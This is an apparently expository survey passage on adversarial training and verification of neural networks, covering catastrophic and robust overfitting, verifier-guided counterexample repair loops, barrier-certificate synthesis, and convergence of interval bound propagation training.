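Around epoch 23, the same FGSM run's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% within a single epoch, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, which means the input gradients at nearby points had become almost perpendicular.

Wong and colleagues had named this failure catastrophic overfitting. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several one-step attacks and tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. Here, the step size is the attack's step α, not the outer step size η.

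| Attack in training, r = 8/255 | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the image itself | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The FGSM result in the first row reproduces what Mądry and colleagues saw years earlier. Stopping that run before the collapse preserved an accuracy of 38.86%.

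Wong and colleagues found that in catastrophic overfitting, PGD accuracy falls to 0% on the training data too, so despite its name it is not a failure to generalise. They could detect the collapse by running five PGD steps on a single training batch. If PGD finds a counterexample for every training example, Φ is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The network still classifies most FGSM inputs correctly. Training has found parameters with low Φ_A and high Φ. This outcome is consistent with Gao and colleagues' theorem for wide networks, which bounds only Φ_A.

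In an earlier example, training weakened the attack because it differentiated through the attack. FGSM training has a similar result even though it uses only the ordinary gradient, with the inputs held fixed.

The first-order gap δ can fail to detect the collapse. If the network classifies FGSM's input correctly with high confidence, the loss is almost flat there, so δ is small no matter how high the loss is at other inputs in the perturbation set.

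### Why a random start delays the collapse

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by making the training inputs more varied. With plain FGSM, the network trains only on corners of the ball.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether training needs varied perturbations by moving every PGD input to a corner of the ball before training on it. The network's accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was unnecessary, at least for a multi-step attack.

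They argue instead that the random start shortens the perturbation. With a random start and α = 1.25r, clipping leaves many coordinates short of the edge, and their formula for the root-mean-square movement per coordinate is

√(r²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6r)) ≈ 0.89r.

For r = 8/255, the random start shortens the typical perturbation to about 7.1/255, which keeps it closer to the image, where FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate. Training with plain FGSM steps of 7/255 and no random start tests this explanation. With early stopping, it reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with plain steps of 8/255. The explanation also covers the failure at 16/255, because a step of 2r from any starting point in the ball ends at a corner, so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation.

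A random start lets FGSM training work at larger radii but does not prevent collapse. On CIFAR-10 it extended the usable range from r = 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. Two-step PGD also collapsed, at larger radii. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255 the random-start version collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not. This reverses the CIFAR-10 pattern, but the ImageNet experiments required too much compute to repeat with several random seeds.

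Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the collapse at r = 10/255 even in a small network, with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter became an edge detector that amplifies small noise, and its weights grew far larger than those of the others. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The large change in this one filter caused the damage, whereas the proofs for very wide networks assume that no unit changes much.

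Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a training penalty for low gradient alignment. This keeps the loss close to linear within the perturbation set, so FGSM still finds nearly the worst input. GradAlign prevented the collapse at every radius they tried, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs, but it made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. *SORA* (2026), on fast adversarial training, still describes both random-start FGSM and GradAlign as comparison methods. However, the radii at which training collapses were measured on convolutional networks from 2020 and may differ for newer architectures.

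Training with a one-step attack can also produce robustness that an exact verifier confirms. Wong and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST with r = 0.3, then verified them at r = 0.1 because exact verification at the training radius took too long. The verifier proved 96.8% of test images robust for the network trained with random-start FGSM, and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD.

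### How rough is the robust loss?

The theorems also restrict the outer step size. With a smooth robust loss, η can be at most 1/L, and with kinks, a larger η makes training zigzag more widely. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied how this roughness depends on the radius. For a loss that is smooth in θ and whose parameter gradient changes at a bounded rate with x, they prove

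‖∇Φ(θ) − ∇Φ(θ′)‖ ≤ L_θθ‖θ − θ′‖ + 2rL_θx.

The first term goes to zero as θ′ approaches θ, but the second does not. The second term accounts for the possibility that an arbitrarily small update makes the worst-case input jump from one side of the ball to the other, a distance of up to 2r. Such jumps cannot be ruled out without strong concavity, and they can be larger when the ball is larger.

They also bound how often gradient descent with a small constant step has large gradients late in training. For any c of at least 2, the probability that the gradient of Φ is longer than crL_θx is below 4/(c² − 2c + 4). At c = 2 the bound is 1, which is uninformative, and at c = 4 it is one third.

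Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several radii r. Over the last 2,000 updates, the gradients were close to zero in ordinary training and grew with r in adversarial training. They take this as a sign that the parameters were still oscillating at the end. But large gradients are weak evidence of failure when a function has kinks, as the example of |b| showed. The gradients were also measured on single batches, so they include batch noise.

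Another of their tests gives more direct evidence of jumps. They moved the parameters of a trained network a short way forwards and backwards along a line and compared the perturbations that PGD found at the two ends. The perturbations were nearly the same along a random direction but differed greatly along the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, where the robust error also rose steeply. This is consistent with the zigzagging between near-ties described earlier. The test doesn't show how much harm the near-ties do, because it compared only the perturbations and not the parameter gradients.

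The sharpest curvature at the end of training also grew with r. The smooth theorems imply that a larger r should then require a smaller η, so training should work for fewer values of η. Liu and colleagues trained on MNIST at r = 0.4 for 100 epochs, using Adam at a range of constant learning rates. Gradually increasing the radius from a small value gave good results over a wider range of rates than using the full radius throughout. It sped up training at low rates and prevented divergence at high ones. Warming up the learning rate instead did not bring similar benefits.

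### Getting stuck at the start

A large radius r causes a different problem early in training. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that gradients over the first 2,000 updates were smaller when r was larger, and the network stayed near its poor starting point for longer.

Training can get stuck permanently if every ReLU unit in some layer outputs zero for all training inputs. No gradient then passes through that layer, and the network gives the same output for every image, perturbed or not. Liu and colleagues report that this usually happens with narrow networks and large perturbation radii. It probably explains at least some of the constant classifiers that Mądry and colleagues obtained.

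Increasing the radius gradually also helps here, and this may explain why the weak-to-strong schedule of Wang and colleagues might improve robustness, since a milder attack lets the network learn something before the full attack begins. The measured benefits are modest. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a linear increase in the radius lowered the error under PGD from 55.0% to 53.5%. For VGG, an older architecture, the error under PGD hardly changed (56.2% and 56.1%), but the error on clean images fell from 28.3% to 23.6%.

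The MNIST results also show that PGD can underestimate the worst-case error. Networks trained with the full radius throughout had an error of 10.9% under 100 steps of PGD but 19.6% under Square Attack, which searches at random without using gradients. PGD missed nearly half of the failures that Square Attack found, so these networks had a substantial value gap even though they were trained on inputs found by PGD.

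### Robust overfitting

Even when training lowers the loss under a strong attack, the network can become less robust on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD at r = 8/255 and cut the outer step size at epochs 100 and 150. The test error under PGD fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the training loss under PGD kept falling.

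The drop at the first cut fits the theory, because a smaller η reduces both zigzagging and batch noise. The later rise lies outside the scope of most convergence theorems, which concern the training loss. These failures look similar if one watches only the robust test error, but they differ on the training data:

| Failure | Φ_A on training data | Φ on training data |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck at the start | High | High |
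| Catastrophic overfitting | Low | High |
| Robust overfitting | Low | Low, as far as PGD can tell |

A better attack addresses catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, which occurs even with PGD. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting, but training for more than 30 epochs still slightly reduced robustness on test images.

Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on every dataset they tried. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, test error rose from 39.0% at its best to 45.6% at the end of training, and on ImageNet at r = 4/255 it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Smoother schedules for lowering η did not prevent this, and none matched the best error of the abrupt schedule. Wider networks had a lower best error but still lost much of that advantage by the end. The wide-network theorems require both more width and more steps,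 but in these experiments extra width reduced the best error on new images while extra steps eventually increased the error.

Stopping early was the most reliable remedy. With 1,000 training images held out to choose the stopping point, a ResNet-18 reached a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at its best epoch. Li and Telgarsky's theorem, which bounds the robust loss on new inputs, also limits how far training may go.

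Early stopping also matched most of the improvements reported for newer training methods over plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues do not name Wang and colleagues' algorithm among those methods, but the choice of epoch changed Rice and colleagues' test error by 8.2 points, nearly three times the largest gain from using a weaker attack early in training. A fair test of that gain would compare the two attack schedules, each at its best epoch as chosen on held-out images.

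## Do the proofs hold when a verifier supplies the counterexamples?

A complete verifier seems an obvious replacement for PGD because it finds a counterexample whenever one exists, while PGD can miss it. Whether the convergence proofs still hold with a verifier depends mostly on which counterexample it returns.

| Result | What it asks of the input found | Optimal verifier | Early-exit verifier |
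|---|---|---|---|
| Danskin's theorem | A maximiser of the loss | Enough with two labels | Not enough |
| Theorem for a strongly concave loss | A small first-order gap δ | Enough with two labels | Not enough |
| Value-gap theorem | A small value gap γ | Enough with two labels | Not enough |
| Theorem for a fixed attack | An input that moves smoothly with θ | Not enough | Not enough |
| Wide-network theorem | Any point of the perturbation set | Enough | Enough |

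### What an optimal verifier supplies

Boetius and colleagues built an optimal verifier for ReLU networks that uses mixed-integer programming. The solver tracks the largest violation it has found so far and a proven upper bound on the violation anywhere in the perturbation set. Once the two differ by at most γ, the solver can stop, because the largest violation it has found is within γ of the true maximum.

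Suppose for now that the solver maximises the loss ℓ itself. Then γ bounds the value gap, as the theorem of Jin and colleagues requires. The theorem's bound on the squared envelope gradient has a floor of 4Lγ, which is 0.4 when L = 10 and γ = 0.01. A squared gradient of 0.4 means that θ lies about 0.03 from a point where the robust loss has a subgradient of length 0.63. Running the solver until γ = 0.001 lowers the floor to 0.04.

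A certified value gap would also be enough for the theorem on strongly concave losses. Under strong concavity, any input with value gap γ is within √(2γ/μ) of the maximiser, so the floor becomes 4L_θx²γ/μ.

These theorems and the available verifiers mostly cover different networks. Both theorems assume a loss that is smooth in θ, whereas Boetius and colleagues note that ReLU networks are the models most verifiers support. With ReLU units, the robust loss may not even be weakly convex, and then the floor of 0.4 doesn't follow, however small γ is.

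### Violation and cross-entropy

A verifier maximises the violation, not the cross-entropy. For an input x, let v be the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct label, so that x is a counterexample when v is positive. With K labels, the cross-entropy is

ℓ = log(1 + Σ_j e^(z_j − z_c)),

where z_c is the score of the correct label and the sum runs over the K − 1 wrong ones. The largest term in the sum is e^v, and the others lie between zero and e^v. Hence

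log(1 + e^v) ≤ ℓ ≤ log(1 + (K − 1)e^v).

Now let v* be the largest violation in the perturbation set. The loss at the most-violating input is at least log(1 + e^(v*)), and no input in the set has a loss above log(1 + (K − 1)e^(v*)). The value gap of the most-violating input is therefore at most

log[ (1 + (K − 1)e^(v*)) / (1 + e^(v*)) ] ≤ log(K − 1).

The value of log(K − 1) is 0 for two labels and about 2.20 for ten. With L = 10, a gap of 2.20 gives a floor of 88, which is too high to be useful. But the bound comes near log(K − 1) only when the network is badly wrong. For ten labels, the bound is 1.61 at v* = 0 and 0.05 at v* = −5, so the mismatch nearly disappears on examples that the network classifies confidently and correctly throughout the perturbation set.

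Stopping the solver early adds little to the value gap. The function log(1 + e^v) never changes faster than v, so an input whose violation is within γ of v* has a value gap of at most log(K − 1) + γ. With two labels this bound is γ, which justifies the earlier calculation.

Training on log(1 + e^v) instead of the full cross-entropy also removes the mismatch. The attacker then chooses both an input and a wrong label, and the loss compares the correct label with only that wrong label. The most-violating input, paired with its highest-scoring wrong label, maximises this loss exactly. The value-gap theorem still applies if the network is smooth, because the proof does not restrict the set the attacker chooses from.

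### An early-exit verifier bounds no value gap

An early-exit verifier guarantees only that the violation v is positive. Suppose there are two labels and the verifier returns an input with v = 0.01, where the loss is 0.698. If the same perturbation set contains an input with v = 10, the largest loss is at least 10.0 and the value gap is at least 9.3. With L = 10, the floor would then be at least 372. Because the largest violation can be arbitrarily large, the verifier's guarantee does not imply a finite floor.

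The situation is better on examples that the verifier certifies, because they have no counterexamples. The correct label has the highest score throughout the set, so the loss is at most log K everywhere in it. The value gap of any input in the set is therefore also at most log K.

The theorem of Fiez and colleagues requires the attack's output to change smoothly with θ, so it fits neither kind of verifier. If the verifier returns the most-violating input, its output can jump across the perturbation set when two inputs are nearly tied. If it returns the first counterexample it finds, its output can also jump, because a small change in θ can alter the verifier's search order.

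### What follows for very wide networks

The wide-network theorem holds for any attack, and Gao and colleagues say it is not hard to extend to randomized attacks. We can therefore define the attack A to return the verifier's counterexample if there is one, and the clean input x_i otherwise.

For a complete verifier, the theorem then has a consequence that the paper does not state. Take two labels and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yf)), where f is the network's output and y is the label, +1 or −1. The loss is at least log 2 at any counterexample and never negative, so if the verifier finds one for even a single training example at step t, then

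Φ_A(θ_t) ≥ (log 2)/n.

Once Φ_A falls below (log 2)/n, which is about 0.00069 for n = 1,000, the verifier has found no counterexample for any training example, and because the verifier is complete, none exists.

The theorem guarantees a step at which Φ_A(θ_t) ≤ Φ(θ*) + τ, where θ* is the most robust network within reach of the starting weights. So if Φ(θ*) + τ is below (log 2)/n, training must at some step produce a network that the verifier accepts. Nobody has to know Φ(θ*) in advance, since training can stop when the verifier finds no counterexample.

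This argument works with any counterexample, however mild, so the verifier can stop at the first one it finds. The verifier can also run only when a fast attack finds nothing, because the two together still return a counterexample whenever one exists.

Let Φ(θ*) and τ each be at most half of the threshold. A network's robust loss is then low enough if its margin yf is at least log(2n/log 2) on every perturbation set. This margin is about 8 for n = 1,000 and grows only logarithmically with n.

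Reducing the optimisation error takes more computation. With n = 1,000, τ has to be about 0.00035. With the unspecified constants set to 1 and R = 10, the two-layer theorem requires a width of 8 × 10¹⁰ and about 8 × 10⁸ steps. Each step requires one verifier run per training example, so training takes about 8 × 10¹¹ runs. The deep ReLU theorem requires a width of about 10²⁹, even with R = 1 and two trainable layers. For comparison, the MNIST network that Boetius and colleagues repaired has about 880 ReLU units.

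The theorem also assumes that inputs lie on the unit sphere, where perturbation sets are curved, but verifiers are usually built for flat-sided sets such as boxes. The conclusion also fails for any example that the verifier leaves undecided when it times out.

### Training on one counterexample at a time

Most of that cost comes from averaging over n examples, which dilutes a loss of log 2 to (log 2)/n. Suppose instead that training asks the verifier for any counterexample in any of the perturbation sets, takes one gradient step on it alone, and repeats until none is left. Let θ* now be a network within distance R of the start whose loss is at most ε on every perturbation set. The proof behind the wide-network theorem gives

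‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − θ*‖² − 2η(log 2 − ε − e) + η²G²,

where e is the near-convexity error and G bounds the length of the gradient. Write c = log 2 − ε − e and suppose that c is positive. With η = c/G², every update lowers the squared distance to θ* by at least c²/G². That distance starts at no more than R² and can't become negative, so training makes at most

(RG/c)²

updates before the verifier finds nothing. The same reasoning proves that the perceptron, an early linear classifier, stops making mistakes on separable data.

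For a two-layer network, the constants are explicit. Suppose the slope of the activation function is at most 1 and changes at a rate of at most 1, and inputs have length at most 1 (they no longer have to lie on the sphere). Then G = 1. The weights never move further than R from θ*, so e is at most R²/(2√m) and no projection is necessary. With R = 10, a million hidden units and ε = 0.14, e is 0.05, c is 0.50, and training stops after at most about 400 updates, regardless of n.

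A million smooth hidden units is still far more than the networks in these repair experiments have. The argument also requires θ* to exist, which depends on the data. But the number of updates looks manageable, and the main remaining difficulty is the computation each verification needs.

### Repair loops

Work with verifiers usually starts from a trained network that violates a property and tries to fix it. Boetius and colleagues study this under the name counterexample-guided repair. Let q(θ, x) be a number that is nonnegative exactly when the network satisfies the property at x. For classification it can be the margin. Repair looks for parameters that minimise some cost J(θ), such as the training loss or the distance from the original parameters, subject to q(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in the specified set. The loop has two steps:

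1. Minimise J subject to q(θ, x_i) ≥ 0 at every counterexample x_i found so far.
2. Run the verifier. If it finds a new counterexample, add it to the list and go back to step 1. Otherwise stop.

Adversarial training takes a single gradient step on the current inputs and then discards them, whereas a repair loop keeps every counterexample and solves a whole constrained problem before it verifies again. Discarding inputs can hinder convergence. Zhou and colleagues found this when they built their benchmark networks with planted counterexamples, because fitting only the newest perturbations often made the network fail on earlier ones. The effect may be milder in ordinary training, where no planted counterexamples conflict with the adversarial training.

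Whenever a repair loop stops, its answer is also optimal. The final θ minimises J under a few of the constraints and turns out to satisfy all of them, so no network that satisfies them all can have a lower J. (If step 1 finds only a local minimum, the answer is a local minimum too.)

The loop is older than neural network repair. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, apply it to engineering designs with uncertain parameters, where the cost and constraints are convex in the design variables. They prove that it converges to a robust optimum if the worst-case search is exact. They can offer no guarantee if the search is approximate, although in their simulations about ten rounds were typically enough for a good solution.

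### When repair must stop

Neural networks make the constraints non-convex, so Boetius and colleagues look for other ways to show that the loop stops. They succeed for models whose q is linear in x, provided that the input set is a closed polytope (a bounded region with flat sides) and the verifier is optimal. Such models include linear regression, linear support vector machines, and deep networks without activation functions.

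A linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum at a corner, so the solver's most-violating counterexample is always a corner. There are finitely many corners, so the solver eventually returns one it has already found. θ satisfies the constraint at every corner found so far, so when the worst corner is one of them, θ satisfies the property everywhere and the loop stops.

A similar proof works for a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron on a box. Its output is monotone in each coordinate when the others are fixed, so we can start from any minimiser of q and move each coordinate in turn to the edge of the box without raising q. This again leads to a corner.

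The loop may still take a very large, though finite, number of steps. A box in 784 dimensions has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶, and the proof doesn't rule out visiting a large share of them. But the argument is directly useful for models with few inputs. Boetius and colleagues repaired linear regression models that predict where a key sits in a sorted database. With one input there are only two corners per property, so they dropped the loop and gave all the constraints to a quadratic programming solver. It repaired 72% of the models under the stricter of two error bounds, compared with 58% and 30% for two repair loops.

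With an unbounded input set, repair can run forever even when the verifier is optimal. One of their examples has a single parameter and requires

max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1 for every real x,

with cost J = max(0, −θ). The best answer is θ = −1, which makes the second term equal to 1. But J is zero for every nonnegative θ, so the loop starts there. The verifier returns some x at or above θ, the loop moves θ to at least x + 1, the verifier returns a still larger x, and so on. Every round takes θ further from the answer.

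Image perturbation sets are bounded, so this kind of escape is impossible. But the worst input of a neural network can lie anywhere in the set and can move whenever θ changes, so the argument about corners fails too. Boetius and colleagues therefore leave open the case of ordinary networks with bounded input sets.

### How vanishing violations defeat repair

Early-exit verifiers can prevent termination even for a linear model on a bounded set. Boetius and colleagues minimize J = |θ| subject to θ − x ≥ 0 for every input x between 0 and 1, so the solution is θ = 1. An optimal verifier returns x = 1 immediately, and one repair then reaches the solution.

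Suppose instead that an early-exit verifier returns x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N. Since J favours small values of θ, each repair moves θ exactly as far as the newest counterexample and no further:

| Round N | θ before | Counterexample x | Violation | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/10 | 1/20 | 3/10 |
| 4 | 3/10 | 1/3 | 1/30 | 1/3 |

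Every x in the table is a genuine counterexample when the verifier returns it. But the violations shrink so fast that they sum to only 1/2, so θ approaches 1/2 rather than 1.

Gradient steps on the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−(θ − x))) avoid this problem. A counterexample is any x above θ, and at every such x the derivative of the loss in θ is below −1/2, however small the violation. Each update therefore raises θ by more than η/2. Starting from zero, θ reaches 1 within 2/η updates, or 20 updates when η = 0.1, whichever counterexamples the verifier picks.

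Repair measures progress by the size of the violation, which can shrink to zero. The logistic loss is at least log 2 at every counterexample, however small the violation, so its contribution can't vanish. But training with this loss may overshoot, and the result is no longer guaranteed to minimise J.

A small change would let repair escape as well. Suppose each repair must achieve q(θ, x_i) ≥ κ at the listed counterexamples, for some positive κ, while the verifier still checks only q ≥ 0. In the example, θ then rises by more than κ per round, so κ = 0.0001 allows at most 10,000 rounds.

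The same idea works for neural networks whose weights stay in a bounded region. Suppose that q changes at most G times as fast as θ in that region. When the verifier found x_i, the parameters had q < 0 at x_i, and all later parameters have q ≥ κ at x_i. Later parameters therefore lie at least κ/G from all earlier ones, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many points that far apart. Whichever counterexamples the verifier returns, the loop must end, either with a verified network or with a list of counterexamples that it can't remove. But the number of points that fit grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so this bound is of little use for estimating the running time.

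### Early-exit and optimal verifiers in practice

Boetius and colleagues ran repairs with both kinds of verifier, using one tool in two modes so that only the choice of counterexample differed. The largest networks were for MNIST and ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In ACAS Xu, 34 networks violated a safety property about distant, slow intruders. For MNIST, the task was to make a small convolutional network robust at r = 0.03 on a group of 25 training images, repeated for 50 groups. Each of these repairs had a three-hour limit. The smaller networks predicted particle collisions or database positions.

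| Networks | Repairs | Success, optimal | Success, early-exit | Median accuracy, optimal | Median accuracy, early-exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 34 | 82.5% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| MNIST | 50 | 96.0% | 100% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| Particle collisions | 100 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| Database positions | 50 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

(For ACAS Xu, accuracy means agreement with the original network.)

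On the ACAS Xu and MNIST networks, the optimal verifier finished in fewer rounds more often than the early-exit verifier did, as the theory suggests. But the early-exit verifier was faster overall in most cases, because finding the worst counterexample takes much longer than finding any counterexample. The optimal verifier also failed more often on these networks, and all of its additional failures were timeouts.

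On MNIST, running the PGD attack first, and the early-exit verifier only when PGD found no more counterexamples, was the fastest method in 70% of the repairs. The early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26%, and the optimal verifier alone was never fastest. PGD was about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier and sometimes found larger violations. On ACAS Xu, though, PGD generally found no counterexamples, so this advantage depends on the network.

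None of the failed repairs ran for the very large number of rounds one would expect from an endless loop. Boetius and colleagues list the reason as an open question. Their repair procedure required a satisfaction of at least 0.0001 instead of zero at each counterexample, which rules out an endless run when the weights are bounded. That can't fully explain the result, because the limit it sets on the number of rounds is so large. More likely, real verifiers don't return sequences as unhelpful as the one in the table.

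The experiments are also small. Each repaired MNIST network is provably robust on only 25 images, and Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that specifications of this size are not practically relevant.

### Verifiers inside the training loop

Control engineering has since become a busy area for training with a verifier. Researchers there aim to train a network together with a certificate, a second function that proves the controlled system safe or stable. One such certificate is a barrier function, which is positive on all unsafe states and at most zero on all starting states. At each time step, its new value is at most a fixed nonnegative multiple of its old value. The function therefore stays at or below zero, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

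The usual method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which trains on a finite set of states, verifies the result, adds any counterexamples to the set, and trains again. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) trains the controller and certificate jointly until the loss is exactly zero, then uses the complete verifier Marabou to search for violations. It adds several points near each counterexample to the training set so that the network doesn't fit just one point. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) also adds nearby points, because its verifier takes a lot of computation and returns one counterexample at a time, while random points close by are likely to be violations too.

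Other methods reduce the number of verifier runs by first using attacks to search for counterexamples. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes adversarial training that continues until a counterexample search finds none. The verifier runs only after that, and if it finds a violation, the network trains on it and adversarial training resumes. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, put branch-and-bound verification inside the training loop.

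Training loops in which a verifier supplies the counterexamples often succeed, but usually without a proof that they must. *Fossil 2.0* (2023), a tool for synthesising certificates, repeats the loop until it has proved a certificate valid or runs out of time. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls it surprising that combining an imprecise learner with a formal verifier works on so many problems. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) proves, under an assumption, that its algorithm terminates. The algorithm switches to the gradient at the worst sample whenever its current direction conflicts with that gradient, but it trains on sampled data rather than on a verifier's counterexamples.

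Chen, Molu and Fazlyab (2024), in *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees*, explain the difficulty: nothing ensures that retraining brings the certificate closer to a valid one, so the alternation may never end. Their solution is to train the whole network first, then freeze every layer except the last. The certificate becomes a weighted sum of fixed functions,

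B(x) = Σ_i w_i φ_i(x),

and at any given state each barrier condition is a linear inequality in the weights w_i. The valid weights therefore form a convex set, and every counterexample cuts away part of the space in which that set can lie. (The version they use has several outputs but keeps this convexity.)

Chen and colleagues move to the analytic centre of the region allowed by the constraints found so far, roughly the point well away from all of its boundaries, instead of making the smallest repair that satisfies those constraints. If valid weights exist for the frozen layers, this procedure finds them in a finite number of rounds. They report that it substantially raised the success rate on examples of several sizes, with two verifiers.

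The one-parameter example shows why a central point helps. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1.5, and values of 1 or more are valid. The midpoint is 0.75, and any counterexample x lies above it. The remaining interval, from x to 1.5, has a midpoint above 1.125, which is valid. One repair is enough whichever counterexample the verifier returns, because each cut removes at least half of the current interval.

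Freezing the early layers also improves the argument based on log 2. For a classifier with two labels, the logistic loss is exactly convex in the last layer's weights, so the near-convexity error e is zero and the network can have any width. The frozen layers may contain ReLU units, which verifiers support. Training the last layer on one counterexample at a time then ends after at most (RG/(log 2 − ε))² updates. Here G is the greatest length of the vector (φ_i(x)) over the perturbation sets, and R is the distance to a last layer with worst-case loss at most ε.

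Both guarantees depend on whether the frozen layers allow a valid last layer. If they don't, one has to retrain the earlier layers, and neither argument limits how often that can happen. Adversarial training before freezing should make a valid last layer more likely, since it pushes the earlier layers towards features that small perturbations change little, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

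## What changes when the verifier returns a bound instead of an input?

An incomplete verifier can compute a proven upper bound on the loss over the perturbation set without searching for a counterexample. Certified training minimises this bound. Boetius and colleagues name certified training as the alternative to counterexample-guided repair when the required property is robustness.

The verifier first bounds how far each wrong label's score can exceed the correct label's anywhere in X_i. Cross-entropy depends only on these differences and rises with each of them, so inserting the bounds gives an upper bound on the largest loss. Write Φ_B for the average of these upper bounds over the training examples. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, treats adversarial and certified training as minimising the two ends of

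Φ_A(θ) ≤ Φ(θ) ≤ Φ_B(θ).

If the upper bound on an example's loss is below log 2, its perturbation set contains no counterexample, which a low loss at the attacked input cannot prove. Φ_B − Φ_A is also at least the average value gap, so it limits how far the attack could have fallen short of the worst case on average.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest bound in common use is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries an interval for every unit through the network. For an l-infinity ball, the input intervals have centres x_i and half-widths r. Each layer then transforms them:

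1. A linear layer Wx + b moves the centres c to Wc + b and the half-widths h to |W|h, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
2. A ReLU layer turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].
3. The last layer gives intervals for the score differences, and their worst ends go into the loss.

The bound is often loose because the intervals don't capture dependencies between units. Take f(x) = relu(wx) − relu(wx) on [−1, 1], with w = 2. The input to each ReLU lies in [−2, 2] and its output in [0, 2], so the interval for the difference is [−2, 2]. But f is zero everywhere, so its maximum is 0 while the upper bound is 2.

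Suppose there are two labels and f is the wrong label's score minus the correct label's. Then Φ is log 2 for every w, while Φ_B = log(1 + e^|w|), which is 2.13 at w = 2. Training on Φ_B shrinks w to zero without improving robustness.

Training on the bound can also do harm. If we subtract w/2 from f, the correct label leads by w/2 at every input when w is positive, and the robust loss log(1 + e^(−w/2)) falls as w grows. But the interval bound on the score difference is w − w/2 = w/2, so Φ_B = log(1 + e^(w/2)) rises with w. For negative w the bound is 3|w|/2, so Φ_B rises even faster as w moves away from 0. The minimum of Φ_B is therefore at w = 0, where the network gives both labels the same score.

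### A gradient without Danskin's theorem

Φ_B is an explicit function of θ, built from matrix products, absolute values and maxima with zero. The chain rule gives its gradient wherever it is differentiable. Computing Φ_B requires no inner search, so the analysis doesn't have to account for an approximate maximiser or use Danskin's theorem. Φ_B still has kinks where a weight changes sign or an interval endpoint crosses zero.

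The chain rule, though, gives the gradient of Φ_B. In the last example, at w = 2, a small descent step on Φ_B lowers w, while one on Φ raises it. A proof that training minimises Φ_B therefore does not show that Φ is low unless Φ_B itself ends up low.

### A convergence theorem for interval training

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove such a result for the two-layer network of the earlier wide-network proofs, with m ReLU units. As there, training changes only the weight vectors w_j and leaves the random signs a_j fixed. For an example with label y_i = ±1, IBP gives a lower bound on the margin:

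u_i = (1/√m) [ Σ_{a_j = y_i} relu(⟨w_j, x_i⟩ − r‖w_j‖₁) − Σ_{a_j = −y_i} relu(⟨w_j, x_i⟩ + r‖w_j‖₁) ].

The training loss S = nΦ_B is the sum of log(1 + e^(−u_i)) over the n examples. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size η goes to zero, so the theorem has no condition on η. The d input coordinates lie between r and 1, and no two perturbation sets may contain parallel inputs.

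Up to constants, the proof needs

r < p²λ₀² / (d^2.5 n⁴) and m ≥ [ d^1.5 n⁴ / (p²λ₀² − r d^2.5 n⁴) ]².

Then, with probability at least 1 − p, training reaches a point where IBP certifies every training example. Here λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the n × n matrix of expected inner products between the gradients of the u_i at the random start. (The printed theorem has n³ in the first condition and a plus sign in the second, but its own derivation gives the versions above. It also has another condition on r, which is looser when n is large.)

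With d = 784, n = 1,000, p = 0.1, λ₀ = 1 and all constants set to 1, the radius must be below 6 × 10⁻²². The width must be at least 5 × 10³⁶ even for r = 0.

Let H be the matrix of inner products at the current weights. While its smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the paper gives the rate

S(t) ≤ e^(2S(0)) S(0) e^(−λ₀t/2).

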